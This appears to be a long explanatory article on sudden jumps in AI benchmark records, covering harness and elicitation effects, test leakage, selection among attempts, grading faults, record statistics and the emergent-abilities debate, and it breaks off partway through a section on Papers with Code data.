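# Sudden jumps in AI benchmark records: real gains, late elicitation and record statistics

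## What a leaderboard record is and what can move it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard ranks AI systems by their scores on a benchmark, and the record is the best score so far. Records often stay unchanged for months and then jump, rising much more than expected from their earlier increases.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a results post from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one piece of surrounding software and 99.9% with another. A little of the gap comes from a setting for how hard the model reasons before it acts, but with that setting at its maximum in both runs, the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%.

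### The model and the software around it

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards unless someone trains the model further. To use the model, someone has to give it a text, called the prompt, and software has to carry its output to wherever it is needed.

For a single exam question that software is trivial. For a game or a programming job of several hundred steps it does a great deal: it shows the model each new state of the task, decides how much of the history the model sees again, and runs the commands that the model writes. This software is the harness (many sources say "scaffold"). Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in an analysis of how harnesses affect scores, list what can go into one:

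- tools such as web search or a command line
- rules for shortening long histories, and a place to store memories
- standing prompts and prewritten guides to particular kinds of work
- calls to other models
- procedures that take the best or the most common of several answers
- steps in which the model criticises its own work

A score for an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps, measures "the harness and the model working together", as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it.

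Gundlach and colleagues compared how much the model and the harness each affect a score, using data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models under more than one harness. They first predicted scores from only the benchmark and the cost of the run, then added the identity of either the model or the harness. Adding the harness improved the prediction more. This result is rough because most of the harnesses appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a harness from the effect of its benchmark. A more important finding for interpreting records is that a harness doesn't help every model equally. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, moving from a general harness to a specialised one raised some models' scores and lowered others'. On most of the benchmarks, changing the harness substantially reordered the models.

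### Five ways to move a record

Take an invented chemistry test with 200 questions and a record of 60%. At least five different events could push that record up.

- A laboratory trains a more capable model. With the old prompt and the old harness, the new model scores 75%.
- Someone finds better elicitation for a model that already exists. Elicitation is everything people do to get a trained model to show what it can do, including prompts, tools, memory, repeated tries and added fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Last year's model gets a calculator and an instruction to check its units, and scores 75%. That is a post-release gain, since it took no new large training run.
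- A developer enters twenty versions of a model and keeps the best result. If each version has a 60% chance on every question, luck alone will typically put the best of the twenty near 66%.
- The organiser repairs the grading. The old grading program rejected correct answers in kilocalories because it expected kilojoules, and the fix adds eight points to the record overnight. Older models gain too, once somebody regrades their answers.
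- The test leaks, or a developer trains for it. The questions turn up on a homework forum and from there in the next model's training data. The model scores 90% on the test and 60% on fresh questions of the same difficulty.

To guard against leaks, organisers split their items into a public set, which anyone can study, and a semi-private set, which they show only to the systems under test. This blocks plain memorisation, but a developer can still generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, says that something like this probably happened to its two predecessors, by accident or on purpose. It cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the model's written reasoning used ARC's number code for colours (green is 3, magenta is 6), although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor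 the benchmark. This is good evidence that the training material included ARC data, but it doesn't show how many points the data added to the model's score.

### Drawing out an ability or supplying it

These explanations are hard to tell apart largely because of the word "latent". A latent ability is a level of performance that a fixed model has not yet shown but could reach with better elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes elicitation as work to "unlock or enhance" such abilities. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies, uses the same two verbs. But unlocking differs from enhancing, since a harness can supply part of an ability as well as draw out what the model already has.

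The extreme case of supplying is a harness that ARC Prize published as a warning. It scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human players' moves, so no model contributes to the score. The same paper describes a harder case. Researchers built harnesses while able to see three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested these harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% with no harness to 97.1% with a harness from Duke. On another game it scored 0% either way. The paper concludes that the model could already read the screen and make legal moves, and that the handcrafted strategy did not carry over to unfamiliar games. Both conclusions seem right. The model played the game using some thinking that people had supplied, so there is no clear answer to whether it already had the ability.

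Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can start from identical scores, so a model's unaided behaviour can't show whether training elicited an ability or created it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest asking whether the model could already produce the behaviour within some finite number of tries. Training counts as elicitation if it makes such behaviour reliable, and as creation if it makes new behaviour possible within that number of tries.

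Their mathematics also explains how a leap can come from an ability that was there all along. Suppose training rewards good answers while penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The odds between a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *b* then change as follows:

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}+\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of an answer before training, $q$ its probability afterwards, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the right one starts out a thousand times less likely than the wrong one. When the last term reaches 4.6, the model still gives the right answer only 9% of the time. At 6.9 it gives the right answer half the time, and at 9.2 it does so 91% of the time. A test that counts only first answers would show almost no improvement as the term rises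 to 4.6, then a jump between 4.6 and 9.2, even though someone who sampled a few thousand answers could have found the right one at the start.

A workable test for whether a new method carries the solution itself has two parts. A method that doesn't carry the solution should work on tasks its designers had not seen, and preferably on other models, and it should add little information compared with what the task demands. Telling a model to reason step by step meets both conditions, while the replay harness meets neither.

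Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn cheapness into a number. They define the complexity of a task *T*, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score $\delta$ when it has access to the model:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

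On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program that small cannot contain a mathematics course, so most of what the higher score required was already in the weights.

No procedure can compute the true length of the shortest program, so every measured length is an upper bound, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a length above which a program no longer counts as short. Shortness is also not enough, because the answer key to a test of 100 four-option questions takes up only 200 bits. The formal definition avoids this problem by averaging over all the questions the task could include, but a real benchmark is a finite list, so a method must also be general.

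Testing whether a harness generalizes requires tasks that weren't used to develop it. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, try them on five development games and revise the code twice. Across 27 development runs, gains were larger on those five games than on held-out games. So gains on development tasks can overstate general improvement even when a model writes the harness instead of a human engineer.

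Researchers with access to a model's weights can test more directly whether it already had a behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrains only a random fraction of a model's parameters, by default for 100 steps, and compares how much of the behaviour appears with how much appears when all the parameters are retrained. It then repeats the procedure on control models of similar size that presumably lack the behaviour. If the tested model shows the behaviour under tighter limits than the controls do, the model probably had it already.

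The line between model and harness also moves over time. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, began as a wrapper around GPT-3, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model, so a technique that had counted as elicitation became part of the model within a few years.

### Four checks on a jump

Reruns and bookkeeping can separate many of these explanations, at least when the older models are still available.

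The *same-harness check* compares the old and new models under the same harness. If the new model keeps its lead, that is evidence that it is more capable. If the lead vanishes, the new harness produced the record. Most results will fall somewhere in between, and then it helps to test all four combinations of model and harness. Suppose the old model scores 40% with the old harness, and the new model scores 70% with the new harness. Swapping only the model gives 45%, and swapping only the harness gives 50%. The new model alone then adds five points and the new harness alone adds ten. The other fifteen appear only when the two are combined, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

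People disagree about which harness models should share. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects that ARC Prize's generic harness threw away private reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to keep. NAAIMES holds that grading should always be identical, but that the way a model produces its answers may vary when the aim is to find its best performance. Gundlach and colleagues would fix the harness people will actually use to measure typical performance, and take the best of several harnesses to measure maximum performance. ARC Prize now reports results from a neutral harness and from a provider's own method separately, which seems the sensible answer.

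The *backfill check* runs older models with the new method. If last year's model reaches the new record, the ability was latent a year ago, and the jump marks when somebody worked out how to use it. This inference holds only if the method is general and uses few resources, because a method that contains the solution will raise older models' scores too. If older models' scores barely improve, the new model contributed something they lacked.

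The *attempt count* is the number of models, versions and tries from which someone picked the record. If the count is large and the margin is narrow, the record is more likely to be a product of selection. Allowing several tries at each problem within a single run can also raise the score. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries, a figure that evaluators call pass@10. Users benefit from those extra points if the system can recognise its own correct answer, say by running the program it has written, but not if the grader picks the answer using the answer key. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, and to tune on one part of the items (typically 70–80%) and report results on the rest.

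The *measurement check* is whether random error, grading faults or the scoring rule could produce the jump. On the invented chemistry test, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a new record of 65% may be noise. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* specifies a single run per result with no averaging, so the results don't show how much scores vary between runs. Anthropic gives an example of a grading fault from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in which a task could require a script without saying where to save it while the grader checked only one location. Correcting the task raises scores without any change in the models.

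A scoring rule can make a real improvement look sudden. If a benchmark gives credit only when ten steps in a row are right, improving from 90% to 97% accuracy on each step raises the score from 35% to 74%. If a jump remains after repeat runs, corrected grading and a finer scoring rule, it more likely reflects a better model or better elicitation.

All four checks can fail to detect training aimed at the test, because a model trained this way beats its predecessor under any shared harness. The best evidence against such training is a good score on new or held-back items, or on a different benchmark of the same skill.

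### Forecasts and release decisions

Forecasters who extrapolate from past records need to know what raised them. If new models raised the records, the next rise depends on the next training run. If elicitation raised them, models already in use may be able to score higher still, and they had the ability earlier than the records suggest. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes how fast the frontier of AI ability appears to advance.

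Underestimating a model's abilities is especially risky when safety is at stake. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. AISI cites research that puts the gains from elicitation on a par with those from five to twenty times more training compute. Donoway and colleagues add that people with few resources might be able to bring out a latent ability after release, since this may take little data and computing power, while teaching the model a new ability is harder.

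## How a record can jump when ability does not

The record on a leaderboard is the best score so far, so it can rise even when typical scores do not. Suppose a hundred teams enter a benchmark one after another, and their scores vary, but later teams are no better on average than earlier ones. The record will still rise several times, stay flat for long stretches and occasionally jump. Probability theory gives the expected frequency of each, which is a useful baseline for judging a real leaderboard.

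The scatter in scores may come from luck in the scoring or from real differences between the models. If it comes from luck, the record holder is no better than its rivals, and its score will probably fall if somebody runs it again. If the differences are real, the record holder is the best entry, even though the field has stopped improving. The formulas are the same in both cases, so a rerun is needed to tell the two cases apart.

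### How often records fall

K. N. Chandler founded the mathematical theory of records in 1952, and Alfréd Rényi published two papers on it in 1962 that later work such as *On multidimensional record patterns* (2019) still cites. Its simplest case assumes that the scores $X_1, X_2, \dots$ are independent draws from one fixed, continuous distribution, so that ties never happen. Attempt $n$ sets a record if $X_n$ is the largest of the first $n$ scores. Each of those $n$ scores is equally likely to be the largest, so

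$$P_n=\frac{1}{n}$$

The first attempt is always a record, the second is one half the time, and the hundredth has a 1% chance. The shape of the distribution makes no difference. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in $n$ attempts:

$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\approx\ln n+0.577$$

The expected number of records is 5.2 in 100 attempts and 7.5 in 1,000. For 100 attempts the standard deviation is 1.9, so the same process could easily produce three records on one benchmark and seven on another.

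Records don't cluster in this model either, as Krug explains in *Records in a changing world*. For attempts $i$ and $j$ both to be records, with $j$ the later one, $X_i$ must be the best of the first $i$ scores (probability $1/i$), $X_j$ must be the best of the scores from $i+1$ to $j$ (probability $1/(j-i)$), and the best of all $j$ scores must be in that later group (probability $(j-i)/j$). Multiplying these gives $1/i\times1/j$, which is the product of the two attempts' separate chances of being records, so a record last week doesn't change the chance of a record this week.

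The same reasoning gives the length of the plateaus. After $n$ attempts, the wait $W$ for the next record exceeds $w$ further attempts only if the best of all $n+w$ scores is already among the first $n$:

$$P(W>w)=\frac{n}{n+w}$$

After 50 attempts, the record has a 50% chance of lasting another 50, a 10% chance of lasting another 450 and a 1% chance of lasting another 4,950. The average wait for a new record is the sum of these probabilities over every number of further attempts, from zero upwards. That sum grows without limit, so the average wait is infinite, although half of all waits that start after $n$ attempts are no longer than about $n$ more.

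Even when nothing has changed, there is thus about a 50% chance of a plateau as long as the benchmark's whole previous history. Krug writes that records of this kind "can be predicted only with hindsight". He shows that if a record has just fallen at attempt $t$, and many records came before it, the previous one fell on average at about $t/2$.

### How large the jumps are

The size of a jump, unlike its timing, depends on the distribution of scores, and mainly on its upper tail, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare.

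Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a ceiling of 80. If the record is $r$, the next score to beat it is equally likely to fall anywhere between $r$ and 80, so on average it closes half of the remaining gap to the ceiling. The first four records average 40, 60, 70 and 75. Individual sequences are less regular, since one new record in ten closes more than 90% of the gap, and about 31% of rises are larger than the previous rise.

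An exponential tail gives a different pattern. Here the chance of a score above $x$ is $e^{-x/m}$, where $m$ is the mean. Given that a score beats the record $r$, the chance that it does so by more than $d$ is

$$P(X>r+d\mid X>r)=\frac{e^{-(r+d)/m}}{e^{-r/m}}=e^{-d/m}$$

The distribution of rises does not depend on the record $r$, so rises do not get smaller on average as the record climbs. The mean rise is $m$, and about 5% of rises ($e^{-3}$) exceed $3m$. A history with ten rises has a 40% chance of including at least one that large. The process that produces the rises stays the same throughout, but most people looking at a chart of them would call such a large rise a jump and look for a cause.

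Jumps between records grow when scores have a heavy tail, meaning that very high scores are less rare than under an exponential tail. Suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^2$ for every $x$ above 1. Then a score that beats the record has a $1/s^2$ chance of being more than $s$ times the old record. Each record is on average twice the previous one, and one in nine more than triples it. In *Records in stochastic processes*, Wergen (2012) gives the general rule that the average spacing between records stays constant for exponential tails, shrinks for lighter ones and grows for heavier ones.

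The shape of the tail for AI benchmark scores depends partly on the scale. A percentage can't go above 100, so rises must eventually shrink, but far below that ceiling the tail could have any shape. A scale without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, allows heavy tails. The records alone will rarely show which shape applies, since even the most frequently improved benchmarks in *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) had only about 15 improvements each. The complete list of attempts, including failures, holds more information. Wergen describes a test that shuffles the scores, adds an artificial steady rise and checks how often one record directly follows another. It can detect a heavy tail from fewer than 64 scores.

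The size of a jump also depends on the unit of measurement. If a record moves from 92% to 96%, 98% and then 99%, the rises are 4, 2 and 1 percentage points, and progress seems to be slowing as scores near the maximum. Measured in correct answers per error, the same record goes from 11.5 to 24, 49 and 99, and each rise is twice the one before. Changing the unit in this way can turn shrinking steps into growing ones, but it never changes which attempts are records.

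Rounding also makes records somewhat jumpier. On a 50-question test, every score is a multiple of two points, so a slightly better model may only tie the record, which then stays the same until a model answers one more question correctly. Wergen and colleagues found that in data from American weather stations, rounding to whole degrees Fahrenheit changed the number of records enough that it could have hidden an effect of global warming. The distortion is worst for distributions with a ceiling, which test scores usually have.

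### The best of many tries

A related branch of mathematics, extreme-value theory, gives the height of the record after $n$ attempts. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the best of $n$ independent draws once someone has shifted and rescaled it to stop it running off as $n$ grows. If its distribution settles down at all, it settles into one of three forms. Writing $G(x)$ for the probability that the rescaled best is at most $x$, they are

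$$G(x)=e^{-(-x)^a}\ (x<0),\qquad G(x)=e^{-e^{-x}},\qquad G(x)=e^{-x^{-a}}\ (x>0)$$

where $a$ is a positive number that depends on the tail. The formula on the left is the Weibull type, the limit for scores with a ceiling like the uniform example. The middle one is the Gumbel type, which covers exponential tails and the bell curve of the normal distribution. The formula on the right is the Fréchet type, for heavy tails that fall off like a power of $x$. The average best score grows at very different speeds in these cases:

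| Distribution of scores | Limit type | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Weibull | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | Gumbel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | Gumbel | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Heavy tail, $P(X>x)=1/x^2$ | Fréchet | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56.1 |

The normal row matters most for scoring luck, because the number of correct answers on a long test approximately follows a normal distribution. On the invented 200-question chemistry test, one standard deviation is 3.5 points, and luck alone lifted the best of twenty models with a true score of 60% to about 66%. The best of 100 such models averages about 69% and the best of 1,000 about 71%, so the gain from luck grows very slowly with the number of models.

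This limits what luck can explain. A single model of this kind has about one chance in a billion of scoring 80% or more, so no plausible number of entries would turn a record of 60% into one of 80%. But on a 50-question test, the standard deviation is 6.9 points and the best of 100 equal models averages about 77%. When a record jumps by a few points on a long test, or by much more on a short one, the number of attempts is the first thing to check. These figures cover only luck in the scoring. If the models themselves differ widely, the scores may have a much heavier tail than the normal curve.

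### Improving fields, growing fields and models built on models

AI models improve, so the assumption of a fixed distribution is wrong for most benchmarks. It is still a useful starting point, because we can relax it one piece at a time and see how each change affects a record.

Ballerini and Resnick studied steady improvement in the 1980s. In their model each score is $X_n=Y_n+cn$, where the $Y_n$ are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the average rises by $c$ with every attempt. The chance of a record then no longer sinks towards zero but settles at a constant level. Krug gives a simple formula for the case where the scatter itself follows the Gumbel curve with width $b$:

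$$P=1-e^{-c/b}$$

If the scatter has a width of 5 points and the average rises by half a point per attempt, the formula gives $P=9.5\%$, so a new record is set about once every 10.5 attempts. In the long run the record must rise as fast as the average, so each new record must beat the last by 5.25 points on average. About one in eighteen beats it by more than 15 points. A steady improvement of half a point per attempt would thus appear on the leaderboard as a flat line with a step every ten attempts or so, and the steps would on average be about ten times as large as the underlying change per attempt.

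Yang looked in 1975 at the number of attempts. If $N_k$ competitors take part in period $k$, all drawn from the same distribution, the chance that period $n$ brings a new record is the newcomers' share of all attempts so far:

$$P_n=\frac{N_n}{N_1+N_2+\dots+N_n}$$

When the number of competitors grows by a factor $a$ in each period, the chance of a new record in a period settles at $(a-1)/a$. Yang estimated a growth factor of about 1.08 from one Olympic Games to the next, which gives a 7.4% chance of a record in a given event at each Games. Olympic records fall far more often than that, so Yang concluded that a growing population could not be the main cause.

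AI benchmarks can attract entries much faster than the Olympics attract athletes. If the number of entries doubles every year, the chance of at least one new record in a given year settles at 50%, even if the average entry does not improve. If scores have an exponential tail with a mean of 5 points, the record also climbs by about 3.5 points a year on average. A chart of the record against the date would look like steady progress. Plotting the record against the number of attempts would correct that impression, but this requires a count of the attempts.

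Successive entries also tend to resemble each other, since developers usually start from an earlier model or harness. The standard model of this is the random walk, in which each score equals the previous score plus a random step that is as likely to go down as up. Majumdar and Ziff, in *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights* (2008), found that the number of records does not depend on the distribution of the steps, as long as it is continuous and symmetric. Wergen's review gives the average after $n$ steps as approximately

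$$\sqrt{\frac{4n}{\pi}}$$

A random walk sets an average of 11 records in 100 steps and 36 in 1,000, against 5.2 and 7.5 for independent attempts. Its hundredth step has a 5.6% chance of setting a record, compared with 1% for the hundredth independent attempt. Long plateaus still occur, because the longest time a record stands grows in proportion to the length of the series. Records in a random walk are real, because the underlying level does move. But the walk has no tendency to improve, so a run of records is poor evidence that another run will follow.

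Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *On the Records* that a forecaster could tell which model is right by looking at what follows a record. They say a second record is more likely after a first if scores are steadily improving, and less likely if the spread of scores is widening. In Wergen's results, however, the effect of steady improvement depends on the tail of the score distribution. A second record becomes more likely if the tail is heavier than exponential and less likely if it is lighter, as it is for normally distributed scores. A forecaster would therefore need some knowledge of the tail to use this test. They would also need data on failed attempts, which, as Berdahl and colleagues point out, many record lists leave out.

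They also collected 171 record histories from sport, games, biology and technology, and found that independent draws from a fixed distribution reproduced almost none of them. The men's 100-metre record, for instance, fell every year from 2005 to 2009. Yin and Wang (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, using data that include AI benchmarks. The simple theory is therefore more useful as a check on hasty conclusions than as a description of progress. It shows that a record can plateau and then jump without any change in the process, but not that this happened in a particular case.

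### Late elicitation as a search

The theory of records also applies to a single model with fixed weights, where the attempts are the prompts, tools and harnesses that people try with it. A toy model is enough to show how this can affect a leaderboard.

Give the model a ceiling $C$, the score it would reach with perfect elicitation. Each trial of a new method reveals a random fraction of that ceiling, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The best of $k$ trials is below a fraction $u$ only if all $k$ of them are, which has probability $u^k$. The average best score is then

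$$C\int_0^1(1-u^k)\,du=C\,\frac{k}{k+1}$$

With a ceiling of 80, the model shows an average score of 40 after one trial, 53 after two, 64 after four and 72 after nine. Its weights don't change, so the 32-point gain between the first and ninth trials comes entirely from ability the model already had when it was released.

The date of the jump depends on when people try new harnesses. Suppose a laboratory releases the model with one harness, nobody tries another for six months, and then a competition prompts eight new ones in two weeks. The average record rises from 40 to 72 in those two weeks. Anyone who saw only the leaderboard would probably attribute the jump to a new model or a sudden advance in the field.

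Unlike a lucky score, this gain persists when the benchmark is rerun. If a developer runs one harness nine times and keeps the best result, a tenth run will tend to score closer to the average. If the developer instead tries nine harnesses and keeps the best one, that harness will keep scoring 72, apart from ordinary scoring noise. Only the search over harnesses finds something that users can benefit from.

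The same model shows what the same-harness and backfill checks would find when both the model and its elicitation have changed. Let an older model have a ceiling of 60 and a newer one a ceiling of 80, and let each method reveal the same fraction of both:

| | One method tried | Best of nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, ceiling 60 | 30 | 54 |
| Newer model, ceiling 80 | 40 | 72 |

A record might rise 42 points, from 30 to 72, when a newer model is run with a better method. The newer model alone would add 10 points, the better method alone would add 24, and the other 8 would appear only when the two are combined. A backfill run, which tests the older model with the better method, would put the older model at 54, so more than half of the jump was available before the newer model existed.

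If the fractions were uniform, you could estimate the ceiling by multiplying the best score after $k$ trials by $(k+1)/k$. A best score of 64 after four trials gives an estimate of 80. I would be wary of doing this with real data.

Developers don't pick methods at random. They may try the most promising ones first, which leaves less to gain later, or combine the methods that worked, which leaves more to gain.

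The toy model's assumption that a method reveals the same fraction of every model's ceiling also fails in practice. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes a way of fine-tuning models on written instructions that lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters (weights) or fewer, and raised scores only at around 100 billion. A backfill run on the small models would have suggested that the whole gain came from the larger model. But researchers soon got the same instruction-following from smaller models of a different design, so the threshold depended partly on the method. The toy model also treats the ceiling as fixed, although a harness that supplies part of the solution raises it.

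### Scoring that needs every step

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the score no longer measures ability directly, and a small gain in per-step accuracy can produce a large jump. If a task has $L$ steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, the chance of a perfect result is $p^L$. With 20 steps, a per-step accuracy of 0.90 gives a score of 12%, 0.95 gives 36% and 0.99 gives 82%.

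The effect is clearest when the error rate falls at a constant pace. Here it halves from each model to the next:

| Error rate per step | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect results on 20-step tasks | 0.004% | 1.2% | 12% | 36% | 60% | 78% |

The first two models look equally incapable, although one makes half as many errors as the other. The next three halvings of the error rate raise the score by 59 points in total. Longer tasks require a lower error rate before scores rise this way. A model completes half of all 20-step tasks once its error rate falls to 3.4%, but completes half of all 100-step tasks only at 0.7%. Scores on two benchmarks of the same skill can therefore jump years apart if their tasks differ in length.

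The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is a strong assumption. If a model with 90% per-step accuracy made all its errors in the same tenth of the tasks, it would complete 90% of the tasks instead of 12%. A model that corrects its mistakes would also do better than the formula predicts. Real curves can be flatter or steeper than the table suggests, and we can only tell which from step-by-step results.

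A pass mark has a similar effect, even on short tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score $Z$ varies smoothly but the benchmark reports only the probability that $Z$ exceeds a threshold. If $Z$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 and the threshold is 60, the pass rate goes from 2% to 50% to 98% as the average of $Z$ moves from 50 to 60 to 70.

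### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated this effect mainly in connection with "emergent abilities". Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. These curves plot scores against model size rather than date, but when developers release ever larger models, the jump also appears in the record.

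In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. They start from the finding that a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as models grow. If that error follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, the chance of getting one token right, and the chance of getting all $L$ tokens of an answer right, are

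$$p(N)=e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}},\qquad \text{accuracy}\approx p(N)^L$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. The first quantity rises gently with $N$. The second stays near zero and then shoots up, and a longer answer makes the turn sharper.

They tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The familiar jump appeared under exact scoring. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, the improvement became smooth. They also generated more test questions, which showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. A short test easily misses this because a model that gets one question in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

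Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigned the highest probability to the right option. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. Image classifiers that improved smoothly on single handwritten digits seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they were given credit only if they classified a whole set of digits correctly.

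The more results researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a jump by chance, as with records. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scoring rules per task and around 10 families of models. That makes some 88,000 combinations, a few of which will probably contain a jump by chance.

This is strong evidence about the arithmetic tasks, where they could rescore the actual answers, but weaker evidence for the general claim. They acknowledge that language models may still have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that exact matching could make small improvements look like a jump, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks with no sequence of steps. The multiple-choice threshold partly explains those jumps.

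The choice of scoring rule does not fully explain these jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout training on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Accuracy began to improve only when a model's prediction error on its training text fell below a certain level. The same was true of the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which are both continuous measures, so changing the scoring rule did not remove the turning point, at least on these exams.

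*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues screened for jumps. Their formula divides the total range of scores by the typical step between neighbouring models. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, too low to count as emergent, although the last step is clearly a jump. More recently, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reported several continuous measures changing abruptly at the same moment. That supports the idea that real discontinuities exist, but the models were much smaller than those that set benchmark records.

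Another explanation is that some of these abilities come from elicitation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed emergence to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. If they are right, part of what looks like a new skill is knowledge that an older model already had and that a prompt made usable.

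The most practical objection is that users often need the whole answer to be right. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the case for partial credit with 100 plus 278, where 376 is a much better answer than −9.34, but an accountant can't use either one. In the same article, Wei replies that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. By that standard, a rise from 12% to 82% on 20-step tasks is a large and real change in what people can hand over to a model, even if accuracy on each step has only gone from 90% to 99%.

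Both sides can be right, because usefulness can change suddenly while the model changes gradually. For forecasting, the partial-credit score is the better one to watch. Someone who had measured per-step accuracy at 90% and saw it rising could have estimated when the 20-step score would rise sharply. But it is hard to find such a measure in advance. Correct digits are easy to count, but there is no equally obvious way to score half of a mathematical proof or a program that almost works. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the work of Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

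## The record histories of hundreds of AI benchmarks

Much of the evidence about past benchmark records comes from Papers with Code, a public website that collected scores from machine-learning papers and arranged them in leaderboards. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used its data to trace records in computer vision and language processing from 2008 to mid-2021. The paper sorted 1,079 record curves by shape: 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed nearly flat for a long time and then shot up.

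About 22% of the curves show a long plateau followed by a jump. That share could change as the histories grow longer, because a curve that had flattened by 2021 might have reached its ceiling or might still rise in another burst.

### When records fall

If attempts were independent draws arriving at a steady pace, each wait for a record would typically be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla, in *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, found that the waits on AI benchmarks instead stayed about the same or lengthened slowly. Growing participation could explain the difference, since more entries a year mean more chances at a record.

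Yin and Wang largely avoid this problem by counting waits in attempts instead of days. Their data cover 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, protein structures, data-science contests, Formula 1 and a laboratory experiment in which people improved a wheel. The AI data come from Papers with Code and cover 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms. They report three regularities across all nine areas.

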